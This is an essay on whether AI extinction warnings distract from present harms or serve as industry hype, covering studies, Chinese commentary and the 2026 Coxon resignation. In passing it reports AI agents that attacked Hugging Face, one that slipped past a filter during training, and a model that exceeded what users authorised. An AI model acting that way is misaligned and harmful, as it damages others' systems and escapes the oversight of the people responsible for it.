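If extinction headlines crowded out concern about present harms, people who read them should rate immediate harms lower. Six of the seven estimates are rises, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance. In the seventh, from May, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. That drop just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after the correction, though it would pass easily without it.

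The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its published figures imply a rough 95% interval of −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in May. The two results differ by more than chance would normally produce. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one statement about immediate harms, whereas people in June rated all of them. Either difference between the experiments might matter. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on immediate harms mixed and reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

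My main doubt is about the ratings. Attention is limited, but a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten. Asking people to rank the dangers or divide a budget between them would come closer to testing what the critics mean. Hoes and Gilardi did collect some rankings and ask people to sign a petition, but they base their published conclusion on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than months of news coverage. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

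If Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) are right, extinction warnings hold too little of the public's attention to draw much of it away from present harms. The writers, whose employers include a campaign agency and a think tank, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long. People avoid thinking about death, find it hard to picture accelerating growth, and see nothing in the scenario that touches their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaign that spends its budget on extinction may therefore be wasting money that would have been well spent on a campaign about jobs.

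The evidence about institutions is indirect. Swoboda and colleagues restate the distraction argument as formal premises, in which extinction talk has four effects: it raises hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, lets companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. They ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, generative AI attracted about eight times as much investment in 2023 as in 2022, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They judge the argument "largely unsupported".

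The critics' best evidence against this claim is what politicians did. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But these examples show only that present harms stayed on the agenda. Nobody can say how many more bills on present harms California would have passed if its legislators had not spent part of 2024 on the one Newsom vetoed.

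Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Because resources are limited, a developer who cares most about bias might put its effort into cleaning the training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might think useless. They also leave the claim that attention is finite out of their formal argument, and reply only briefly that attention is "not always zero-sum". They therefore test the version of the argument about who gains from the warnings more rigorously than the version about scarce attention, which Richards and colleagues defend at length. One of the writers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the pause letter, though this is no reason to discount the reasoning.

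Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and grants which suggest that interest in AI ethics and funding for its organisations held steady or grew after extinction became a popular subject. Müller and Spielkamp cite the 336 million dollars that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given to AI safety research. This shows that safety research is well funded, but showing displacement would require knowing that some of the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or labour. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than 200 million dollars for work on AI's current effects, without saying over how many years. Both causes therefore had new funds, probably from different donors, and we can't infer much from either sum about what the other cause lost.

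### Regulators, and readers in China

The survey result leaves most of the original complaint unanswered, because Hanna and Bender complained about regulatory attention and no regulator took part in the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as persons, cites the finding of Hoes and Gilardi alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Both could be right, since voters may go on caring about deepfakes while the officials who plan an international summit devote its programme to loss of control.

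The experiments cannot show much about China either, because the participants were American and British and the headlines imitated an American newspaper. Chinese readers may start from a different view of the technology. In the questionnaire that the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance ran after the pause letter, 86% thought that the continued development of large models would be good for society. Among readers that optimistic, an extinction warning might be the first worrying thing they hear about AI and could increase their concern about its other harms, or it might have no effect. Nobody seems to have run the experiment in China.

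Public concern also has less influence on Chinese ministries, so if extinction warnings displace anything in China, they more likely do so among officials and their advisers. The first chance to look for this came on 11 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, when the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. As Liang Zheng, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, summarised them, the rules required reliable sources of training data, a notice to users that content came from AI, and liability for those who cause damage. Western critics were asking for rules like these. The administration must have started drafting before the letter appeared, so the timing does not prove that the letter had no influence, but it does suggest that talk of extinction had not taken over the regulator's agenda.

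### Chinese comments on the pause letter

Liang's summary comes from the fullest early set of academic comments, which the reporter Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎) compiled for a page in the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* on 12 May 2023, soon after Hinton left Google. The extinction statement came out more than two weeks later, so the people Shen interviewed were arguing about a moratorium and Hinton's warning.

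Liang was sceptical about AI. He compared intelligence to a sphere, on which the Go program AlphaGo is the size of a pinpoint and large models are the outermost layer, still far from the core. Shen adds that many technical people see ChatGPT as a "high-tech parrot" and do not think the situation is critical. The harms discussed are current or close: phishing messages, cloned voices, and what Zhang Weiqiang, of the Tsinghua spin-off RealAI, calls a deeper "information cocoon", in which a chatbot gives its user one answer instead of the many a search engine gave.

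The page therefore contains two parts of the Western argument, the documented harms and the doubt about superhuman machines, but nobody on it claims that one concern takes attention from the other. Liang's conclusion is nearly the opposite of Hanna and Bender's. They say that regulators are focusing on the wrong problems, whereas Liang thinks that regulators have reacted in good time, and cites the British white paper, Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the Chinese draft as reasons not to worry too much. Shen reads the letter as being about the present and does not accuse it of distracting anyone. In Shen's reading, the signatories fear that AI will dissolve the meaning of human life and break up social relations, not that machines will soon outthink us. Yet just before this, Shen quotes the letter's question about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity.

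The parrot image is weak evidence of influence from *Stochastic Parrots*, because the Chinese computer scientist Zhu Songchun had already used parrots in a widely read 2017 essay to describe AI that imitates without understanding. Liang's and Zhang Weiqiang's arguments can at most be said to resemble the Western one.

Zeng Yi, whom Shen interviewed for the same page, signed the letter but agrees with Bender about the machines. He says present systems only process information in a way that looks intelligent and have no real understanding. He still warns that generative AI can turn potential risks into actual ones within weeks, and that the challenge may be more urgent than climate change. His word for "actual", 实存 (*shicun*), is so close to the Chinese terms for existential risk that a translator could mistake his sentence for a prediction of extinction. But the next clause shows that he means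 urgent, short-term risks to society. Zeng accepts the documented harms but leaves out the claims that greater dangers are far off and that warning about them is a distraction.

Other signatories also had mixed motives. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quotes one, Zhang, who worried about lost jobs and did not agree with everything in the letter. Another, Cai, thought that only a couple of years remained and that nobody should count on a smarter AI to have compassion for us. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, signed the letter and planned to ask students not to use ChatGPT for a semester while the university settled its policy on homework and examinations. Ngan, at least, treated a letter that raised the replacement of humanity as an occasion to deal with a problem on campus. These three cases are only anecdotal,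 but they are evidence against the claim that extinction warnings crowd out concern for present harms.

In *'Good swimmers are more likely to drown.' Have we created a monster?*, a column for *Shanghai Daily*, the retired Shanghai University sociologist Gu Jun told Lu that it might be too early to ask whether China should pause. He said the country had to improve its algorithms, computing power and data "before we talk about everything else". Like the Western critics, Gu is arguing about priorities, but he puts national development first, not the people whom AI harms. He also does not call the larger danger speculative. He expects AI to replace human beings, at least in part, and thinks this cannot be stopped. He shares none of the steps of the distraction argument, though an English reader who saw only his remark about priorities could easily take him for an ally of Gebru.

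The reasons that Zeng's survey organisers reported for opposing a pause or doubting its effect also do not include distraction from present harms. Supporters of a pause listed unemployment, misuse and the destruction of the world together. A few opponents said the state should not tilt its investment toward large models, because they doubted that such models lead to real intelligence. They were objecting to excessive enthusiasm for the technology, not to fear of it.

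The complete Western argument reached Chinese readers within days, as news. On 3 April 2023 the Hong Kong site of the broker uSMART Securities carried a Chinese version of the Reuters story in which experts objected to the letter's use of their research. In it, critics accuse the Future of Life Institute of putting imagined doomsday scenarios before more urgent concerns, such as racist or sexist bias programmed into machines. The headline quotes an expert who found some of the claims 精神錯亂, "mentally deranged", which is harsher than "unhinged", Bender's word in the English story. The Chinese version also repeats an error from the original, that the institute gets its money mainly from the Musk Foundation. Reuters later corrected this to "a major" donor. The Chinese version therefore made the critics' suspicion of the letter's backers seem slightly better founded than it was.

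This is a translated news report, so it shows only that from early April 2023 Chinese authors could read in Chinese the claim that talk of doomsday hides bias.

The closest thing to a Chinese restatement appeared two weeks later in English, on EqualOcean, a site that covers Chinese business. Yunfeng Zhang (2023) argues in *What Should We Really Worry About Facing Large AI Models?* that the use of language models in an oppressive system is "much more concrete and urgent" than a hypothetical dystopia. Zhang says the risks have always come from the concentration of power in the hands of large players, the replication of systems of oppression, disruption to the information ecosystem, and damage to nature through wasted energy, not from powerful AI. Bender had posted the same contrast on Twitter at the end of March, followed by the same four harms in the same order, but Zhang does not name her.

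This is much stronger evidence of borrowing than resemblance alone, since two writers are unlikely to arrive at that sequence independently. It still fails the test for citation, because the article doesn't tell readers whose argument it is. Zhang takes over the documented harms and the doubt about powerful AI, but leaves out the claim that attention is scarce. The article asks people to "sound as many alarm bells as possible" to wake regulators, which makes sense only if alarm attracts attention to the subject. Zhang's conclusion is also very different from Bender's. Zhang praises OpenAI for gradually releasing its systems to the public, and asks the laboratories only to be more open about their data and training.

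Two oddities in the English suggest that the text passed through Chinese. Zhang calls the dystopia "anti-utopian", the literal meaning of the ordinary Chinese word 反乌托邦. And a phrase from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about avoiding situations with only "one shot to get it right" appears as "one-off successes", the kind of error that comes from translating a phrase into another language and back. If the text did pass through Chinese, a Chinese version of Bender's list probably existed by mid-April 2023, and somebody had dropped her name along the way.

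## The claim that extinction warnings are hype that serves Silicon Valley

Most people who call extinction warnings a distraction also call them hype, but these are separate arguments. The distraction argument is that the warnings use up the audience's attention. According to the hype argument, the people giving the warnings exaggerate what AI can do and benefit from the exaggeration. Either argument can be right without the other, since a warning might raise a company's value without changing public concern about biased software.

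"Hype" covers several claims that need different evidence. The most common is that the warnings advertise the product, because software that could kill everyone must be powerful. Some critics mean that the warnings help firms escape accountability, because legislators who are discussing a future superintelligence are not asking who should pay for the harm current models do. Others mean that the warnings express an ideology, a set of beliefs about humanity's destiny that its holders mistake for science.

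If the advertising claim is right, firms that issue warnings should attract more money, and if the evasion claim is right, regulators should treat them more gently. The ideology claim predicts neither. It is also hard to reconcile with the advertising claim, since people who sincerely think their work may end the world are not saying so just to sell it. Both can be true only if a firm can profit from a fear that its employees really hold, which is what the more careful critics say. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes only the ideology claim. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the laboratories' "ideological commitments to superintelligence" for their failure to reform, and he thinks the people who run them are too strange to act reasonably.

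### TESCREAL

The best-known account of the ideology uses the acronym TESCREAL, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined. They explained it in a public conversation, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They coined it while writing a paper about the people who shaped the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The acronym saved them from repeating each person's affiliations. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who joined the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a "singularity", has close ties to the rationalists and the effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism.

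Its letters stand for these movements:

- Transhumanism, the wish to go beyond human limits.
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that a self-improving AI will soon leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism, which adds the settlement and re-engineering of the universe.
- Rationalism, a community that tries to improve how people reason.
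- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good.
- Longtermism.

Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and traces it to early twentieth-century eugenicists, the connection that interested Gebru most.

Torres claims that the bundle contains two schools. Accelerationists want AI as fast as possible, and "doomers" such as Eliezer Yudkowsky expect it to kill us. According to Torres, both imagine the same future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. If so, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction would share an ideology, and both would reassure investors that the technology is nearly all-powerful. Gebru adds that Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists.

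Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. A medieval peasant would notice that American Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and equal laws, but would be wrong to conclude that the parties agree. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. An effective altruist may fear AI and not want to settle space. Brennan adds that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive soon, so they don't need longtermist arithmetic to justify their concern. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual and the philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". People who think AI may drive us extinct within thirty years will worry about AI, and people who don't will worry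 more about climate change.

Brennan is right that the TESCREAL label cannot settle whether a warning is true, or even what a given person believes. But the last step goes too far, because people's estimates are influenced by those around them. A researcher who has spent ten years among friends who take an intelligence explosion for granted may well put the odds higher than an equally clever outsider would. TESCREAL is useful as a history of who influenced whom, but it is a poor explanation of someone like Geoffrey Hinton, who came to his fears late, after a career in machine learning. It is also an odd way to sort people, since Torres, as Brennan notes, supports a moratorium on AI research, and so does Yudkowsky.

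The acronym does not seem to have caught on in China. Torres's *Salon* essay is available in Chinese, but it appeared before the term was in public use. Chinese writers who look for an ideology behind the warnings tend to point instead to what they call Cold War thinking.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The hype argument, familiar since 2023, became front-page news again after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. In a thread on X, reproduced in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe it could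 kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied in advance that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives tone down in public the fears they express in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, agreed with the man who had resigned. He put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*, Marks also circulated a letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

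Anthropic was then weeks from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that might reach two trillion dollars. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes two readings of Hubinger's post that spread at once, one that it was a disastrous communications lapse and the other that it was calculated fear marketing. The second reading had supporters across American politics. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* repeats a contributor's observation that AI executives issue ominous warnings and then raise huge sums. From the right, The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* calls the episode "an op", though its writer thinks people should take the concerns seriously even if the motives are bad.

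Richard Seymour gave the left's fullest version a week later, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses "criti-hype", a term from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, for criticism that draws on hype and adds to it. Seymour thinks Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but that their belief is useful to the industry anyway, because a machine that could destroy us also seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. The danger even becomes a reason to build the machine, since worse people will get there first if conscientious people hold back.

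Seymour's argument that the danger is imaginary depends on the meaning of "goal". He says a language model has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does. Researchers talk about its goals because doing so predicts its output well, but these goals are patterns that observers have noticed and do not cause anything. In Bostrom's story, a misaligned system acquires further goals, such as self-preservation and the control of resources, and these do cause things. Seymour thinks criti-hype depends on confusing the first sense with the second.

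This distinction is sound, but it matters less than Seymour suggests. If describing a system as having a goal reliably predicts that it will break into a computer to reach that goal, the computer's owner has a problem whether or not the system has an inner life. Seymour also describes a model as a fixed function with no persistence over time. That is roughly true of a trained model on its own, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were models that engineers had connected to tools and allowed to run for long periods, and they passed messages to one another.

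In *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball avoids arguing about probabilities because he thinks that doing so already lets the industry win. He is troubled by who counts as an expert. Journalists assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, and when Hinton told a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the interviewer could only respond with astonishment. Ball quotes Emily Bender's complaint that reporters treat industry insiders with credulity and put critics in a "sceptics box". He thinks boosters and doomers are closer than they look, since both proclaim the technology's awesome power. He also makes the evasion claim, quoting Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says that rules built on a future fantasy "lose sight of where the real power lies".

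Ball makes a good point about expertise. People who train models know a great deal about how they behave in training and have no special knowledge of how governments or armies would respond to them. But everyone in the debate, including Bender, has similar limits, and Hubinger's knowledge of Anthropic's alignment research is still relevant to what he reported, which included that his own team had no solution.

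Writers on the left disagreed. Garrison Lovely wrote a *Jacobin* cover story on the same quarrel two years before Seymour's piece. In *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, he says that the fight between people worried about extinction and people worried about existing harms conceals a more important divide, between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more human. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, leaves open whether AI will kill us and objects to giving private companies such power in either case, a position that does not depend on the hype argument.

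### Profitable and true

A warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct. Smoke alarm manufacturers profit from the fear of fire, but house fires are a real danger. Self-interest does weaken a warning as evidence, and how much depends on how likely an AI company would have been to issue the same warning if its models were harmless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would warn the public with a probability of 90% if its models were dangerous and 80% if they were not. Someone who thought the danger 10% likely before the warning should think it about 11% likely afterward. If the company would warn only 10% of the time when its models were harmless, the same person should move from 10% to 50%. People who see the warnings as advertising think the real situation is like the first case. A warning is more like the second case when the speaker gives something up to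 make it, which is why so much of the argument in September was about what people had given up.

*Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿), notes that Coxon gave up shares by leaving about two months before they vested, and that he says he therefore has no reason to talk up the company's value. The newsletter Big Technology replies that speaking out has other rewards, including podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though its writer adds that this does not invalidate the warnings. Nobody has shown that Coxon had any such offer. A financial motive is harder to rule out for Hubinger, who kept his job and presumably his shares.

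OpenAI also delayed some of its own work. On 18 August 2026 it said that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, or training by reward, that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. In late September it announced a second pause, which covered other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models wherever they used tools. The Press Trust of India traced the second pause to an agent that had slipped past a filter during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had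 not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

Idle training time is expensive, and so is a product that customers cannot buy, so a company that only wanted to look powerful would have had cheaper ways to do it. Big Technology similarly argues that the warnings are "a massive failure" if they are marketing, because they invite hearings, bans on data centres and delays just when the laboratories need fast growth to justify their valuations.

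Critics have two good replies. One is that the pauses followed particular failures. Lawyers at any firm whose software has broken into another company will want the software stopped. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, made a similar point, telling OpenAI and Anthropic that they faced enormous product liability and should stop pretending that slowing down was altruism. On this view, the pauses are evidence that OpenAI feared what its agents were doing in 2026, but only indirect evidence about extinction. The other reply is that investors may not punish a company for building a dangerous model. Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the American site TechCrunch, suggested that they may see such a model as a sign of technical leadership and value the company more highly. She did not think the warnings were necessarily planned, and her colleague Sean O'Kane thought the recent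 incidents looked more like the result of companies not understanding their models than like polished publicity.

No one appears to have tested whether extinction warnings help AI companies raise money. These companies raise large sums so often that a warning will nearly always come shortly before a funding round. The pattern that *The New Republic* describes would therefore exist even if investors ignored the founders' warnings. Swoboda and colleagues raised the same problem about the investment boom of 2023.

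AI companies faced more scrutiny in September, which weakens the evasion claim. After the posts by Coxon and Hubinger, lawmakers urged new rules, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing. Stilgoe could fairly answer that this was the wrong kind of scrutiny, because a ban on a future superintelligence holds nobody accountable for the attack on Hugging Face. But the claim would be stronger with an example of a firm that escaped a penalty because officials were preoccupied with extinction.

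Finally, many of the people who warn have no shares to sell. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before Anthropic existed. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want the industry shut down, and Zeng Yi works for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Ball mentions several of these people himself, but argues that the industry decides which outsiders people hear. Gebru and Bass (below) answer that some of the outsiders depend on money from the same donors as the laboratories.

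Prominent people who dismiss the extinction warnings also have an interest in the outcome, so if such an interest disqualifies Anthropic, it disqualifies them too. NOWnews' *為何「AI三巨頭」要喊放緩發展？*, a Taiwanese report that relays the BBC and Fox News, lists the leading figures who dismissed Coxon. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. Brad Gerstner runs an investment firm. Clément Delangue, who compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioner repairman about climate change, runs Hugging Face, which Nvidia was about to buy.

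### Liu Yongmou and Wang Peng

The suspicion that Silicon Valley stages its safety disputes appeared in China well before Coxon. Liu Yongmou (刘永谋), a philosopher of technology at Renmin University in Beijing, wrote an article for *Social Sciences Weekly* (社会科学报) about what AI alignment is and whether it is necessary. He was prompted by the conflict inside OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. Many observers saw the affair as a fight between caution and commerce. By one account, Liu ended by suggesting that it might have been a high-quality publicity stunt for AI.

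That account is a weak source. It comes from *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment*, a blog post by minogame that contains GPT-4's summary of Liu's article and that Google's Gemini then translated into English. The summary or translation seems to have introduced an error. The English text attributes Liu's definition of alignment to Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and dates it to 2020, but the wording and the year both fit Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, whose Chinese title is 人机对齐, "human–machine alignment". Anyone who wants to quote Liu on the publicity stunt needs the Chinese original.

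The rest of the summary shows that Liu's position differs from Bender's or Seymour's. He asks what a machine should align with, given that human values conflict and change. He doubts the two main methods, because a machine that imitates people also copies their irrelevant habits, and inferring what they want requires assuming that they are rational. He worries most that people will adapt to machines and lose their autonomy. He thinks that only humans should make rules, and that they should stop any line of AI development that might harm them. So Liu suspects hype in the proposed solution, alignment, rather than in the danger, and he calls alignment itself a potentially very dangerous attempt. The Western source he quotes is a sympathetic account of alignment research, and the summary mentions no ethics researcher, so at most his remark about publicity resembles the Western argument.

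The blogger, who works on algorithms, welcomes Liu's article as a blow against speculators in China's own "AI circle", whom Liu apparently does not target. The post warns that without such voices the country will fall further behind the "imperialist colonial powers". Much of this is sarcastic, though it is hard to tell how much. The post also includes a point-by-point rebuttal of Liu written by GPT-4, which defends alignment. Liu had suspected OpenAI, GPT-4's developer, of a stunt. The blogger thought the rebuttal was the better half of the post.

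Wang Peng clearly borrows from Karen Hao. Wang is a senior expert at the research institute of Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies and itself a developer of large models. His 2026 essay, which Zilan Qian published in English as *The Road to AGI May Have Been Wrong From the Start*, names Hao and relies on her book *Empire of AI* throughout. He takes from her the idea that OpenAI ran from the beginning on the rule "must be first, or perish". He argues that this rule removes the option of not building AGI, since hesitation helps the bad guys; turns every question about method into a question about size; and casts any critic who wants to slow down as an enemy of humanity. In his account, Elon Musk supplied the fear and Altman the imagination that persuaded investors, governments and even competitors.

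Wang also argues that once one company had built a much bigger model, the others had to follow or lose funding and staff, even if they doubted that bigger models led to general intelligence. His example is Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom he presents as a scientist who preferred small, specialised systems but had to join the race to keep his access to computing power. His argument does not require anyone to be lying, because the story has set everyone's incentives.

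Wang's essay comes closer than any earlier text in this account to an explicit Chinese citation of a Western critic for the hype argument. It names Hao and her book, and its argument depends on them. It is still an imperfect case for two reasons. Wang mainly describes the fear of losing a race, and extinction appears chiefly in the writings of a man who threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in April 2026. Hao is also a journalist, not one of the ethics researchers who began the dispute, though she has much in common with them. Wang has interests of his own, and his translator cut the last part of the essay because it promoted his education product.

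Wang, like Hao, describes the conflict as one between companies and everyone else. He rejects the belief that China can win on cheap electricity, arguing that demand for computing grows exponentially and power supply does not. Other Chinese writers divide the sides differently.

### From which company to which country

Dong, the Tsinghua researcher whose article for *China Daily* opened with Hinton in Shanghai, argues that a threat to everyone's survival has failed to unite anyone because defining the risk has become a competition in itself. People could measure the blast and radiation of nuclear weapons and then design rules, she says, but nobody can prove to everyone else whether AI's greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by superintelligence. Whoever gets their definition accepted as the scientific consensus will therefore shape the rules, the markets and perhaps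 the world order. In her view, this reverses the usual sequence, because people build a story about risk and then deduce the technical threat from it.

Dong's first examples are countries. The United States stresses "existential risks" from "frontier models". "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable systems, and Dong thinks it draws attention to Silicon Valley and makes American firms both the source of the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, which suits its experience in regulating data. China says that AI safety is a global public good and that a few nations should not monopolise it. Among companies, OpenAI emphasises alignment and Anthropic emphasises its "constitutional AI", and each claims special strength in the field it emphasises. She says that even philosophers and economists warn of the dangers that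 make their own professions valuable.

Seymour and Dong would agree that "frontier risk" flatters American companies, but they differ on who loses by it. Seymour is concerned with workers and the people AI already harms, many of them in the United States, and Dong with the countries that must negotiate in somebody else's vocabulary. Chinese officials and scholars call the ability to set that vocabulary discourse power, although Dong does not use the term. Western critics want regulators to stop taking their agenda from firms, while Dong wants several systems of governance to compete and learn from each other rather than follow a single framework.

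The article has no notes and mentions none of the Western critics, so it shows only that her argument resembles theirs, not that she borrowed it. She writes that risk is constructed but that "acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", and so rejects the conclusion many readers would draw from the article. She considers solid technical research and contingency plans essential whatever anyone calls the danger. She asks the public to learn to see the interests behind each story without being paralysed by prophecies of doom. She also counts China's slogan among the stories that serve the people who tell them, which is more even-handed than most writing on either side.

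Her account of the American position describes the laboratories and the Biden administration better than it describes the government in office when she wrote. President Trump had already revoked Biden's order on AI, and when the warnings came in September 2026 he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating. If the president rejects the vocabulary that is supposed to serve the country, her sentence is too broad in making "the US" its subject. The word "frontier" may also be becoming less useful to the US. It referred to American systems when they had no rivals, but Chinese commentators now claim that Chinese systems are only months behind.

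### September 2026 in the Chinese press

The Chinese press first took Coxon at his word. Two days after he resigned, *顶尖AI模型训练师离职，炮轰美国科技巨头：拿人类生命下注*, a report on the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), said that a leading trainer of AI models had attacked the American technology giants for gambling with human lives. The headline used his prophecy to criticise the companies, whereas Seymour dismissed the prophecy in order to criticise them. A report by ifanr on the same day listed seven insiders with similar fears, and asked in its description whether talk of doom was alarmism.

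The hype argument followed within the week, through Americans. On 14 September the technology channel of the Phoenix news group relayed a TechCrunch discussion in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), or "AI companies keep warning of human doomsday: real worry or another way of showing off?" The article includes Korosec's argument that the warnings are a display of ability. It also presents the distraction argument plainly in Chinese, through Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, who warned that talk of superintelligence and extinction can easily take up all the available attention, at the expense of jobs, data centres' energy use and the climate. The reporter concluded that the warnings probably mix sincere worry, a real problem of control and a signal to investors. That verdict is sensible, and it accepts part of the hype argument.

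Five days later ifanr went further in *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), which asks whether the "AI apocalypse" is a business. It repeats the American blogger Kevin Bass's accusation that Anthropic had built a self-sustaining system, in which the same circle helps to raise the alarm and then receives the budgets, authority and referee's role that come with solving the problem. Yann LeCun, a machine learning pioneer who has long dismissed AI doom, had reposted the accusation. It combines the claim that the warnings are advertising with a charge of regulatory capture. LeCun's repost does not verify either charge. ifanr's own remarks were gloomier. It argued that AI will take everyone's job if the doomsayers are right, and that the jobs AI created will vanish if it is a bubble that bursts, and it asked what the point of worrying was.

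By then the Chinese press was also covering an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published on 12 September. In it he called on the industry to slow down. He wanted outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with other governments, including China's. He also wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to stop Chinese firms from "distilling" American models (training a cheaper model on a better one's answers), and to limit any slowdown so that the democracies kept their lead.

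The *Global Times* responded the next day with a commentary. According to *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*, a report by Hong Kong's HK01, the commentary called the essay a "Cold War script" dressed up as a voice of reason, and said its real purpose was to contain China and preserve Washington's monopoly. Yet the commentary accepts that rapid progress in AI has brought safety risks, ethical dangers and a crisis of control that all of humanity shares. Reuters' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* quotes the commentary's claim that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control", which makes sense only if loss of control is a real possibility.

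Hu Xijin, the paper's former editor, makes the same concession in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu 2026). He believes that Amodei wants to reduce the danger, and that the danger is pressing. Nearly everyone he knows who uses OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, installs it on a separate computer so that it cannot access their bank passwords. But he thinks Amodei wants both to slow a technology that is slipping out of control and to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI, which Hu considers almost as capable and far cheaper. Hu judges any proposal from Silicon Valley by what Washington could do with it, because he sees AI as still embedded in geopolitics rather than the reverse.

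This version of the hype argument has firmer evidence than the American one in one respect. Seymour has to infer what the industry gains from extinction warnings, while Hu can cite Amodei's open call for chip controls and his statement that the lead over China was to be preserved. Amodei's stated reason was that China could become dominant if the democracies held back and it did not, so any agreement would need strict verification. Even if that reason is honest, his proposal would require China to slow down while it is behind.

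A weaker version appeared in the *Global Times* three days later. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports the view of Chinese experts that Amodei, who wants to slow down, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who rules out a moratorium, both aim to contain China. Both men did invoke China. But if slowing down and refusing to slow down are equally proof of containment, no American policy on AI could count as evidence against it. The nationalist site Guancha took a lighter tone in *AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), complaining in the title that Americans drag China into it whether they slow down or not. It cites Sacks's remark that companies that really think their models are dangerous are free to slow down on their own.

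In a report by Taiwan's *United Daily News*, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that spreading "threat narratives" only disrupts the global governance of AI. He was answering a question about Musk and others who had called China's strength in AI a possible danger to national security. Out of context, his comment could easily be mistaken for government support for the hype argument, but he was talking about claims that China is a threat, not about extinction.

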